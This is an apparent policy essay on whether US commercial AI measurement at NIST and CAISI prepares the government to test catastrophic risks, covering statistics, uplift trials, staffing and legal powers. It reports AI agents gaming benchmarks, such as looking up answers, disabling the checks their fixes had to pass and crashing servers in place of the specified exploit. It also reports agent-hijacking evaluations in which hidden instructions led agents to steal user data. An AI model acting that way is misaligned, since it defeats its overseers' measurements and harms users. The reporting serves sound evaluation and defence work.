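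The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but how far they standardize prompts depends on what they want to learn. For elicitation, which AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation", they may have to adjust the prompts for each model, including to reduce refusals, and should record every change. Commercial testers who learn to do this well have a skill that is useful for risk testing, although risk testers may need to go much further.

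In August 2026, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which helps organizations design tests for their own uses of AI. It sets out a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). An organization starts from its objectives and assembles a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. A security agency could presumably start from a threat model, as a hospital would start from its clinical goals. The framework would help the agency organize the test, but the agency would still have to supply the threat model and the specialists.

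CAISI's work on cheating is useful for testing both products and catastrophic risk. NIST defines cheating as an agent exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers implemented it. CAISI built a tool that searches logs for cheating and ran it on its past evaluations. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles, some agents had looked up the answers online. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, some had found newer versions of the code or disabled the checks that their fix was supposed to pass. On these two benchmarks, at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to each kind of cheating. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% did, because agents crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw the task specified.

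Other testers have found larger effects. NIST says that models' scores fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that could be passed only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

However, what counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Crashing the server spoils the measurement for a buyer who wants to know how good a model is at finding flaws, but a crash may be the harm that worries a government testing whether the model could disrupt a hospital's computers. A risk tester can reuse CAISI's search tool, but would have to search the same logs with different rules.

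### Average success and a determined attacker

Commercial benchmarks usually report average success, because customers want a product that works nearly every time. Catastrophic-risk testers need to know what a determined person could get out of the model. A 5% success rate would make a product nearly useless, but it could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

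| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

Even a perfect safety record in testing can leave a lot of doubt. If a model never succeeds in 100 trials, its true success rate could still be close to 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 10%, testers would need about 1,420 trials without a success. Running that many is easy with short questions (AITE's genome test already has 10,000 trials) but much harder when each trial is a long attack on a simulated network.

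The Kimi K3 network test had only ten attempts, one of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 12% of the time at the low end of that range, and almost certainly at the high end. The test provided useful evidence that the attack was possible, but only a rough idea of how reliably the model could do it.

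Real attempts are not fully independent, which makes NIST's statistics particularly useful. Suppose two models both succeed in 5% of attempts across 20 attack tasks. Model A has a 5% chance on every task, while model B always succeeds at one task and always fails at the other 19. After 50 attempts at each task, model A will probably have solved 18 or 19 tasks, and model B will still have solved one. Model A is far more useful to a persistent attacker, even though the two models have the same average score.

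The statistical mixed models in AI 800-3 divide the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one NIST example, a set of AI models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task about simple tables, the AI models answered repeated questions more consistently, and more of the variation came from differences in question difficulty. NIST presents this as a way to understand benchmarks better. A risk tester could use the same calculation to estimate how much an attacker would gain by trying again.

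The attacker also has to recognize a success. Someone breaking into a server knows when an attempt has worked, but someone with 50 versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is correct, and trying each one takes time and materials. The average success rate matters more to that person. So ordinary reliability measures may be more relevant to biological tests than to cyber tests, even though the tasks and scorers are harder to reuse for biology.

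Attackers also learn from their failures, which a fixed benchmark does not capture. NIST told its advisers in March 2026 that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. CAISI has built an automated system that evolves attacks on AI agents by keeping the most successful ones and varying them. It measures how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model, which is much closer to what a risk tester needs than an average score. This measure also helps companies that want to deploy agents safely, so a commercial program could plausibly have paid for it.

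### Do general scores predict dangerous capabilities?

If a model's ordinary benchmark scores reliably predicted its dangerous capabilities, risk testers could use commercial measurement for part of their work. Early evidence suggested a strong link. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks into a single general capability score, weighting the benchmarks to explain as much of the variation between models as possible. The score explained about 71% of it. They then compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge.

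Models that performed better overall also had more hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation between the two (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between math scores on two American college admission tests. But the models were far weaker than those of 2026, and answering questions about dangerous subjects is very different from carrying out an attack.

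Newer studies also find a large general factor in benchmark scores, although they disagree about its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half, using a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI separately found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Among the earlier analyses reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, and another found three distinct abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in which models researchers tested and to overly narrow sets of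 benchmarks.

These studies mostly cover ordinary abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous ones. The cause of the general factor also matters, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so developers cannot improve a model at one task without improving it at the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but general scores would be a safe guide to dangerous capabilities only in the deep one. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at acting as agents without being exceptional at advanced mathematics.

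A general benchmark can miss large differences in cybersecurity skill. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared seven models. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, ranged only from 85.5% to 90.2%, while their scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. SWE-bench Verified, a more practical benchmark, ranked the models in nearly the same order as CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The rank correlation was about 0.9. This makes sense because repairing software and exploiting it use many of the same skills.

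Even a good ranking is weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Kimi K3 came close behind the leading closed models on many general benchmarks. But NIST found that it did not achieve the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in an average of 20. An estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability based on its general scores would have been much too high.

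Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides something closer to an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

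So developers can change a dangerous capability separately from general ability, at least somewhat, and a buyer could not tell from the coding score that Moonshot had done this. But the reduction was small compared with the overall improvement. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, so the score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed the most relevant material. This suggests that much of the hacking ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, as we would expect if the deep explanation were right. The reduction might also matter little to a persistent attacker. If the released model's failures were random, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, more often than one attempt with the version without the reduction.

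General scores are a worse guide to whether a model will refuse to help. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into harmful answers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models choose dangerous tools when they have the option, found little relation between that tendency and general ability. Refusals are also a poor guide to capability. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, models' refusal rates had almost no correlation with the functional risk of the sequences they produced, while skill at generating biological sequences strongly predicted that risk. Safety benchmarks also differ in what they measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight of them across 134 models and found that they measured three different things.

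A government with a good commercial program could still use ordinary scores to decide which models to test first. A large jump in coding ability would be a good reason to schedule a cyber test. Using the scores to exclude models from testing would be much riskier, as would relying on an old result after a developer releases an update. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only about three months after Kimi K3, the model with the 33.3% result.

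## Can the same staff do both jobs?

A government can copy a test harness in minutes, but finding people who can use it well takes much longer. A dangerous-capability assessment involves at least six roles, although one person in a small team may fill several.

| Role | Work in a dangerous-capability assessment | Does commercial measurement employ such people? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Decides how many trials to run and what the results can support | Yes |
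| Evaluation engineer | Builds and runs the harness and the isolated environments | Yes |
| Elicitation specialist | Tries to bring out the most a model can do | Partly, to tune prompts and attack products |
| Expert in biology, chemistry or cyber offense | Writes tasks and judges whether the answers would work | Often in cyber, rarely in weapons-related biology or chemistry |
| Cleared analyst | Uses classified knowledge to define threats and interpret results | Rarely |
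| Official who turns results into advice | Tells decision-makers what a result means and what they could do about it | Yes, but mostly for advice on standards and purchasing |

The first two roles overlap most. NIST's December 2025 job advertisement, *Apply on USAJobs*, sought a research scientist for the CAISI team that studies AI in workplaces and other real settings. The duties included designing sound evaluations, finding where systems become unreliable, and improving benchmarks, automated scoring and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Someone who did this well could help with most dangerous-capability tests, though the advertisement didn't ask for knowledge of weapons.

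Commercial work only partly prepares staff for elicitation. Companies pay people to attack their products, and commercial testers often adjust prompts to get a fair score. But they have little reason to spend weeks training a model to do something no customer wants.

The fourth role is the hardest to fill from a commercial program. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon and a consultancy had 67 experts grade attack plans written by non-experts. The technical graders had weapons expertise, a completed or nearly completed PhD in a relevant field, or decades of experience at nuclear reactors. Another 32 graders knew how terrorists and criminals operate, in many cases from ten or more years in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. A benchmark program might employ a few of the chemists, but would have no work for the counterterrorism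 experts.

Cleared analysts mostly work in other departments. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and NIST says evaluators from across the government may take part.

Officials who give advice need access to decision-makers as well as technical knowledge. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This suggests that good measurement alone did not give CAISI a reliable way to turn results into policy.

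### Uplift studies need a different kind of team

Benchmarks test a model on its own. Uplift studies also test people, so they require skills from medicine and social science, such as recruiting participants and keeping a control group away from AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks relevant to work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. On the main measure, completing three core tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

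The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

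Much of the work went into keeping the comparison fair. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the participants' laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally anyway. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different groups, so that the assessors could not tell which participants had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers from NIST's Randomness Beacon, so a general measurement service helped a risk study in a small way.

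Hong and colleagues were careful but still misjudged the difficulty. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The real rates were so low that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Trying again with easier tasks would have required new participants and another eight weeks, whereas a benchmark tester can write easier questions and rerun the model the same day.

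The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI and whose staff helped run the trial. METR thinks the main barrier to running more of these trials is talent, especially people who are excellent at operations, and that cost matters less. It notes that LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, cost an estimated $2.9 million. But cost is a serious barrier for CAISI, which receives $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two trials a year, the pace METR suggests, would use 38% of that.

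Recruiting participants and judging their work are also large jobs. For the study of attack plans, Amazon and its partners invited more than 7,000 people, checked the qualifications of over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI, and others stepped in when the grades were too far apart. By the study's criteria, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and found in a new test that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

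A much smaller trial shows why the statistician matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's test with 20 participants, ten using its new model, Beam, and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons. The trial is too small to support this conclusion, because one success in ten leaves as wide a margin of error here as in the Kimi K3 network test. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary internet searches. A statistician who had only worked on product tests would probably have spotted both problems.

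Commercial measurement can teach more of these skills if it includes trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers in AI safety and in human performance both use "uplift" for changes in what people can do with AI. The practical problems are similar too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labor. They worried about control groups secretly using AI and about companies updating a model in the middle of a study. One interviewee had recruited law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive.

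A team that had dealt with these problems in a study of office productivity would be much better prepared for a misuse study. But it could not recruit real attackers the way it had recruited real office workers. It would have to use substitutes, whose motives and persistence may be quite different.

Governments cannot count on hiring people who already have this experience. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for a government, and ten had worked on just one uplift study. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts, and by the later rounds most of the names people recommended were already on the list. The field is very small, so a commercial program that ran productivity trials could add usefully to it. CAISI has listed such trials among its projects, and NIST is taking comments on the draft uplift guidance until February 22, 2027. But the Kimi assessments described earlier used automated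 tasks, so they gave CAISI no practice in managing participants.

### CAISI's borrowed experts

CAISI filled many of its gaps with other organizations' experts. Within the government, it draws on them mainly through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it formed in November 2024 and chairs. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories to the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members lend expertise and technical infrastructure, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

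CAISI also has agreements with METR, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Scale AI and several universities. Another agreement covers more than 290 organizations in NIST's AI consortium. According to NIST, these agreements provide access to private benchmarks and data, and allow CAISI's improved benchmarks to be shared. So some of the outside expertise reaches CAISI as finished test questions. Its engineers can run these without being able to write them, but that isn't enough when someone has to judge a model's unexpected answer.

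By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). A small center probably could not have done this without partners. However, the total doesn't separate tests for weapons risk from tests of general ability.

CAISI's reliance on outside experts may mean that skill in measuring products does not carry over to judging advice about pathogens. If it did, CAISI would have less need of the national laboratories. The reliance may also mean that what carries over is CAISI's ability to bring experts together. A measurement agency is used to working with companies, universities and other departments, and it can set up a joint test without employing every specialist.

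CAISI's borrowing may reflect how rare the skills are more than it reflects CAISI's commercial work. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and exists to test risks from AI, but it still commissioned RAND to run an uplift study of cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that study, which gave half of 157 participants access to AI. The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly insignificant. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5.

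But the history of TRAINS weakens the second reading. When it formed the taskforce, CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute and was carrying out a presidential memorandum on national security. The intelligence and weapons experts joined because the government had given CAISI a security job, and a body that only ran product benchmarks might not have attracted them. Commercial measurement seems to build good connections with industry and academia, but those with security agencies depend more on a mandate to test for serious harm.

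Borrowed experts also answer to their own employers, and in an emergency the national laboratories and health agencies might need their biologists at the same time as CAISI. CAISI would still need at least a few specialists of its own, if only to know what to ask for and to judge the answers.

### What ordinary software skills found

CAISI's early work on hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions is the best evidence that general technical staff can do security testing. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the staff started with AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests from ETH Zurich. They spent several days fixing bugs, making the tests run in parallel and connecting AgentDojo to Inspect. They also added more serious attacks, including ones that stole large amounts of a user's data or ran an untrusted program. The agent, which used Anthropic's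 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, frequently carried them out.

Much of this was ordinary software work, and it revealed risks that the original tests had not covered. Simple statistical reasoning helped too. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The largest gain required more specialized skill. CAISI worked with red teamers from UK AISI to design attacks for this model, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% with the new ones. An ordinary benchmark team that stopped at the existing attacks would have thought the agent fairly secure.

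CAISI later found another source of help with attacks, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. CAISI helped design the analysis for the resulting paper. That analysis is largely a statistician's work, while the public supplied the creativity and persistence that the attacks required.

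These results support the argument for commercial measurement, but mainly in cybersecurity, where businesses already want to prevent hijacking and a tester can see whether an attack has worked. A public contest to extract advice about pathogens would be reckless, and most software engineers could not tell which entries were dangerous.

### Hiring people and keeping them

The December 2025 advertisement offered $120,579 to $195,200 a year and required US citizenship. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, and calls this a fraction of what private companies offer even median AI talent. It also criticizes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic.

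The pay gap weakens the argument because it is probably largest for engineers and AI researchers, whose skills carry over best. A commercial measurement program could train excellent evaluators and then lose them to the companies whose models they had been testing. Biologists and counterterrorism experts may get fewer offers from those companies, but a commercial program is less likely to hire them.

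MeriTalk reported that the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill that would authorize CAISI, would expand the government's authority to hire technical AI experts. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, says the bill would extend NIST's own authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035. Faster hiring would help with the bureaucracy but do little about pay unless NIST could also raise salaries.

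Other proposals would give CAISI more money or create new institutions. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, higher than the ABC News figure, and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for its work on AI readiness. IFP also wants Congress to create a foundation to help NIST find talent. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that CAISI provides "a base of expertise" but recommends a separate research center that could recruit more easily and work on a larger scale.

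Supporters of commercial measurement can reply that an existing team attracts specialists. Good researchers like to work with other good researchers, and a biologist might prefer a center that already has engineers and working software. CAISI makes a similar appeal on one recruiting page, which calls it "a startup within government". The argument is plausible, but a recruiting page is poor evidence of who joined. In March 2026, NIST was still asking its advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster.

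The team may also have become a less attractive place to work since then. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Researchers who want their work to be public would have less reason to join. The planned White House moves would keep three experienced officials in government but leave CAISI with fewer senior people to guide new staff.

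The job advertisement, the recruiting page and the March 2026 briefing don't give the staffing figures that would answer much of this question. They omit how many people CAISI has in each role, how those people divide their time between commercial and risk work, and how many have security clearances. They also leave out vacancies, turnover and how much time TRAINS members contribute. It would be most useful to know how many people hired for commercial measurement later worked on a dangerous-capability test, and how long they took to become good at it.

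## Does a measurement body gain the legal power to test?

Even a well-staffed laboratory can't test a model that its developer refuses to hand over. In the illustrative calculation, getting legal access takes 24 months whether or not a government has a commercial measurement program. American and European law offer some evidence on whether that assumption is reasonable.

"Legal authority" covers four powers that a legislature can grant separately:

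- publishing a standard, which describes how to test a product or how it should perform;
- obtaining a model, with enough access to test it properly;
- compelling a test, by ordering a developer to submit a model or to test it and report the results;
- acting on the result, for example by delaying a release, requiring safeguards or imposing a fine.

A government can have some of these powers without the others. CAISI tested Kimi K3 although it could not compel Moonshot AI to do anything. A laboratory can buy an ordinary product, such as a toaster, in a shop and test it, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. A government that wants results before release therefore needs either the developer's consent or a law requiring access.

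### What Congress has given NIST

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its basic statute, as amended, directs it to develop measurement methods, help industry use them, and coordinate the government's work with private standards bodies. None of those duties lets NIST demand a company's product or keep it off the market.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. It also lets NIST set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail and how attackers exploit them. A dangerous-capability test could fit within this language, but the Act gives NIST no way to get a model from an unwilling developer.

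NIST does write some binding rules for the government's own computers. The Secretary of Commerce can make NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards, such as FIPS 140 on encryption, compulsory for federal agencies. Companies that sell to those agencies then follow the standards because their customers have to.

Congress has given NIST stronger powers in one field, building collapses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, engineers studying the World Trade Center struggled to get blueprints and to save steel from being recycled. Congress then passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST enter the sites of serious building failures and subpoena evidence. NIST already employed building scientists, which probably made it an obvious choice. This is good evidence that a measurement body can later gain the power to demand access and evidence. But it took a disaster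 and a new law, and the power applies only after a building has failed and doesn't let NIST make a city change its building code.

### Access by agreement

CAISI gets unreleased models from American developers through memoranda of understanding and research agreements. It signed its first memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. A memorandum records what each side intends to do and is usually not enforceable in court.

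A cooperative research and development agreement is more formal. Federal law has let government laboratories sign these with companies since 1986. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and it must protect the company's trade secrets. It can also keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. These terms suit a company that wants help with a product, but they are less suitable for risk testing if the public needs to know the results.

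Both arrangements are voluntary, and a company that signs can generally leave later. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and CAISI wants five weeks to test it, CAISI can cite the agreement, appeal to the company's goodwill or ask senior officials to intervene, but it can't order a delay.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Congress has not written CAISI's current responsibilities into law, so an administration can rearrange them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

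Voluntary access can still produce good tests. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. The power to compel companies therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. More money, more staff and closer ties to the rest of government seem to have helped UK AISI get more from voluntary access. However, this evidence comes from companies that agreed to cooperate, and a government most needs legal power over companies that don't cooperate.

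### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Suppose NIST publishes a method for testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. Nobody has to use it. A regulator could change that in four steps:

1. A standards body adopts the method after its members reach broad agreement.
2. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use such consensus standards in their work, unless doing so would be impractical or conflict with other law.
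3. An agency that already regulates the product proposes a rule, considers public comments, and incorporates the standard by reference. This means that the rule names the document instead of reprinting it.
4. Companies that break the rule face the penalties in that agency's own statute.

The 1995 Act doesn't give anyone new power over companies. It sets out which documents agencies should prefer when they use power they already have. The Food and Drug Administration could use the procedure for AI in medical devices, because it already decides whether many devices may go on sale. No federal agency has similar general authority over language models.

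Incorporation by reference is also slow to adapt. The rule covers only the edition it names, so the agency has to amend the rule when the standard changes. That may be tolerable for a standard on electrical plugs, but a test of AI capabilities can become too easy within months.

A government agency can also require its suppliers to follow a standard by putting it into their contracts. In 2015, NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a guide to protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The Defense Department required its suppliers to follow the guide by the end of 2017. An inspector general's audit in 2019 found that contractors were not doing so consistently, and the department later created a certification program to check them. It began requiring certification in new contracts in November 2025.

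Courts can also give a voluntary standard some legal force. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what reasonable care involves, though it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them. Some legislatures give standards more weight. A 2018 Ohio law offers businesses sued over a data breach a defense if they had reasonably followed a recognized security framework, such as NIST's.

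### Can these routes reach an unreleased model?

Purchasing is the most promising of these routes. The government could refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't submit its new models for testing before release. A developer's decision would depend on how much it valued government business compared with avoiding a delay. It could decline to bid, or sell the government an older model and keep its newest one outside the contract.

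A regulator would have authority over unreleased models only if Congress granted it. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt. Lawyers can then demand a company's internal test records, and that prospect may encourage developers to test more carefully, but it may also make some of them reluctant to record what their models can do.

The United States came closest to compelling these tests in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. NIST was to write guidance for the testing, but the power to demand the results came from the Act. The order did not require developers to give NIST their models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

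The government has also used powers that come from outside NIST's statutes. In 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer, even though CAISI and NIST are both part of the department. The controls did not depend on any authority that NIST had gained through measurement.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals from 2026 would write CAISI into law. None is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

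| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a standard | Voluntary testing standards | Support for voluntary NIST standards | Voluntary standards, plus binding rules for auditors |
| Obtaining a model | From public or voluntary sources | By voluntary agreement | Private auditors get access to large developers' systems |
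| Compelling a test | No | No | Regular audits, and extra ones if the center orders them |
| Acting on the result | No new enforcement power | No regulatory or enforcement power | Fines for breaking audit and disclosure rules, but no power to block a release |
| Money for the center | No sum in the section creating it | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| End date | None in that section | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
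| Progress | Introduced February 2026 | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

The Future of AI Innovation Act is the closest to pure commercial measurement. It would task the center with helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It also provides for testbeds with the Energy Department that would prioritize security problems such as offensive cyber capabilities and weapons threats.

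The bill's confidentiality rule could be a problem for risk testing. Only CAISI and the company could see confidential material that the company provided, although CAISI could share aggregated, anonymous information. Read literally, this would stop CAISI from showing the material to weapons experts in other departments, whose help it needs. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version of the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, so a voluntary center has had some support, but not enough to become law.

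H.R. 9363 has advanced further, with the House Science Committee approving it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would mostly keep CAISI's existing voluntary system in place for five years. Developers could agree to classified or unclassified evaluations. The White House would have to include the center's director in discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This might give CAISI more influence, but the center would have no power to regulate companies or enforce anything.

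The committee narrowed CAISI's role in publishing standards. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the center to publish standards itself after consulting AI developers. The substitute dropped this duty and left the center to support NIST's laboratories in developing standards.

H.R. 9363 would also bar the center from publishing information from developers without their consent, and bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. In 2014, Congress put a similar limit on information that companies give NIST for its cybersecurity framework. These limits probably make companies more willing to cooperate, but they could also make it harder to act on a worrying result. If a voluntary test showed that a model gave detailed help with a pathogen, CAISI could warn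 the National Security Council. But if another agency then tried to restrict the model, the company could argue that the government had no right to use the finding.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient." He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and one to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially appointed technical experts. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House ceiling on funding. It also reports that figures for CAISI's current budget differ because some include a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years.

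CAISI could gain more authority later. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move it out of NIST and give it additional powers. The study would consider only places within the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

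At the same meeting, the committee approved bills directing NIST to write voluntary guidelines on federal data for training AI, develop voluntary resources for documenting models, and run a voluntary program to track AI flaws. So far, Congress has been more willing to give NIST new tasks than new powers.

The third proposal, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is much stronger. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released it in June. It would put the center directly under the Commerce Secretary and have it license private auditors. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most computationally demanding models would have to hire one of these auditors and give it timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor would judge whether the company was adequately reducing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this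 as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, including help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control.

The audit could reach an unreleased model, because a developer's safety plan would have to cover models it uses internally, and the auditor could ask to see any system it reasonably needed. But the auditor would mainly check the company's safety arrangements. The draft does not require a specific test for dangerous capabilities or give CAISI's own testers the auditor's right of access.

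The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refused access, but according to Transformer, a developer would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations. The first audits would be due a year after the law passed, and the requirement would end after three years, so the system would operate for only about two years unless Congress renewed it. The center would have to report each year on gaps in its legal authority, which could help it argue for more authority.

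The draft would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. Transformer says this provision nearly eliminated the draft's chances of passing in the current Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

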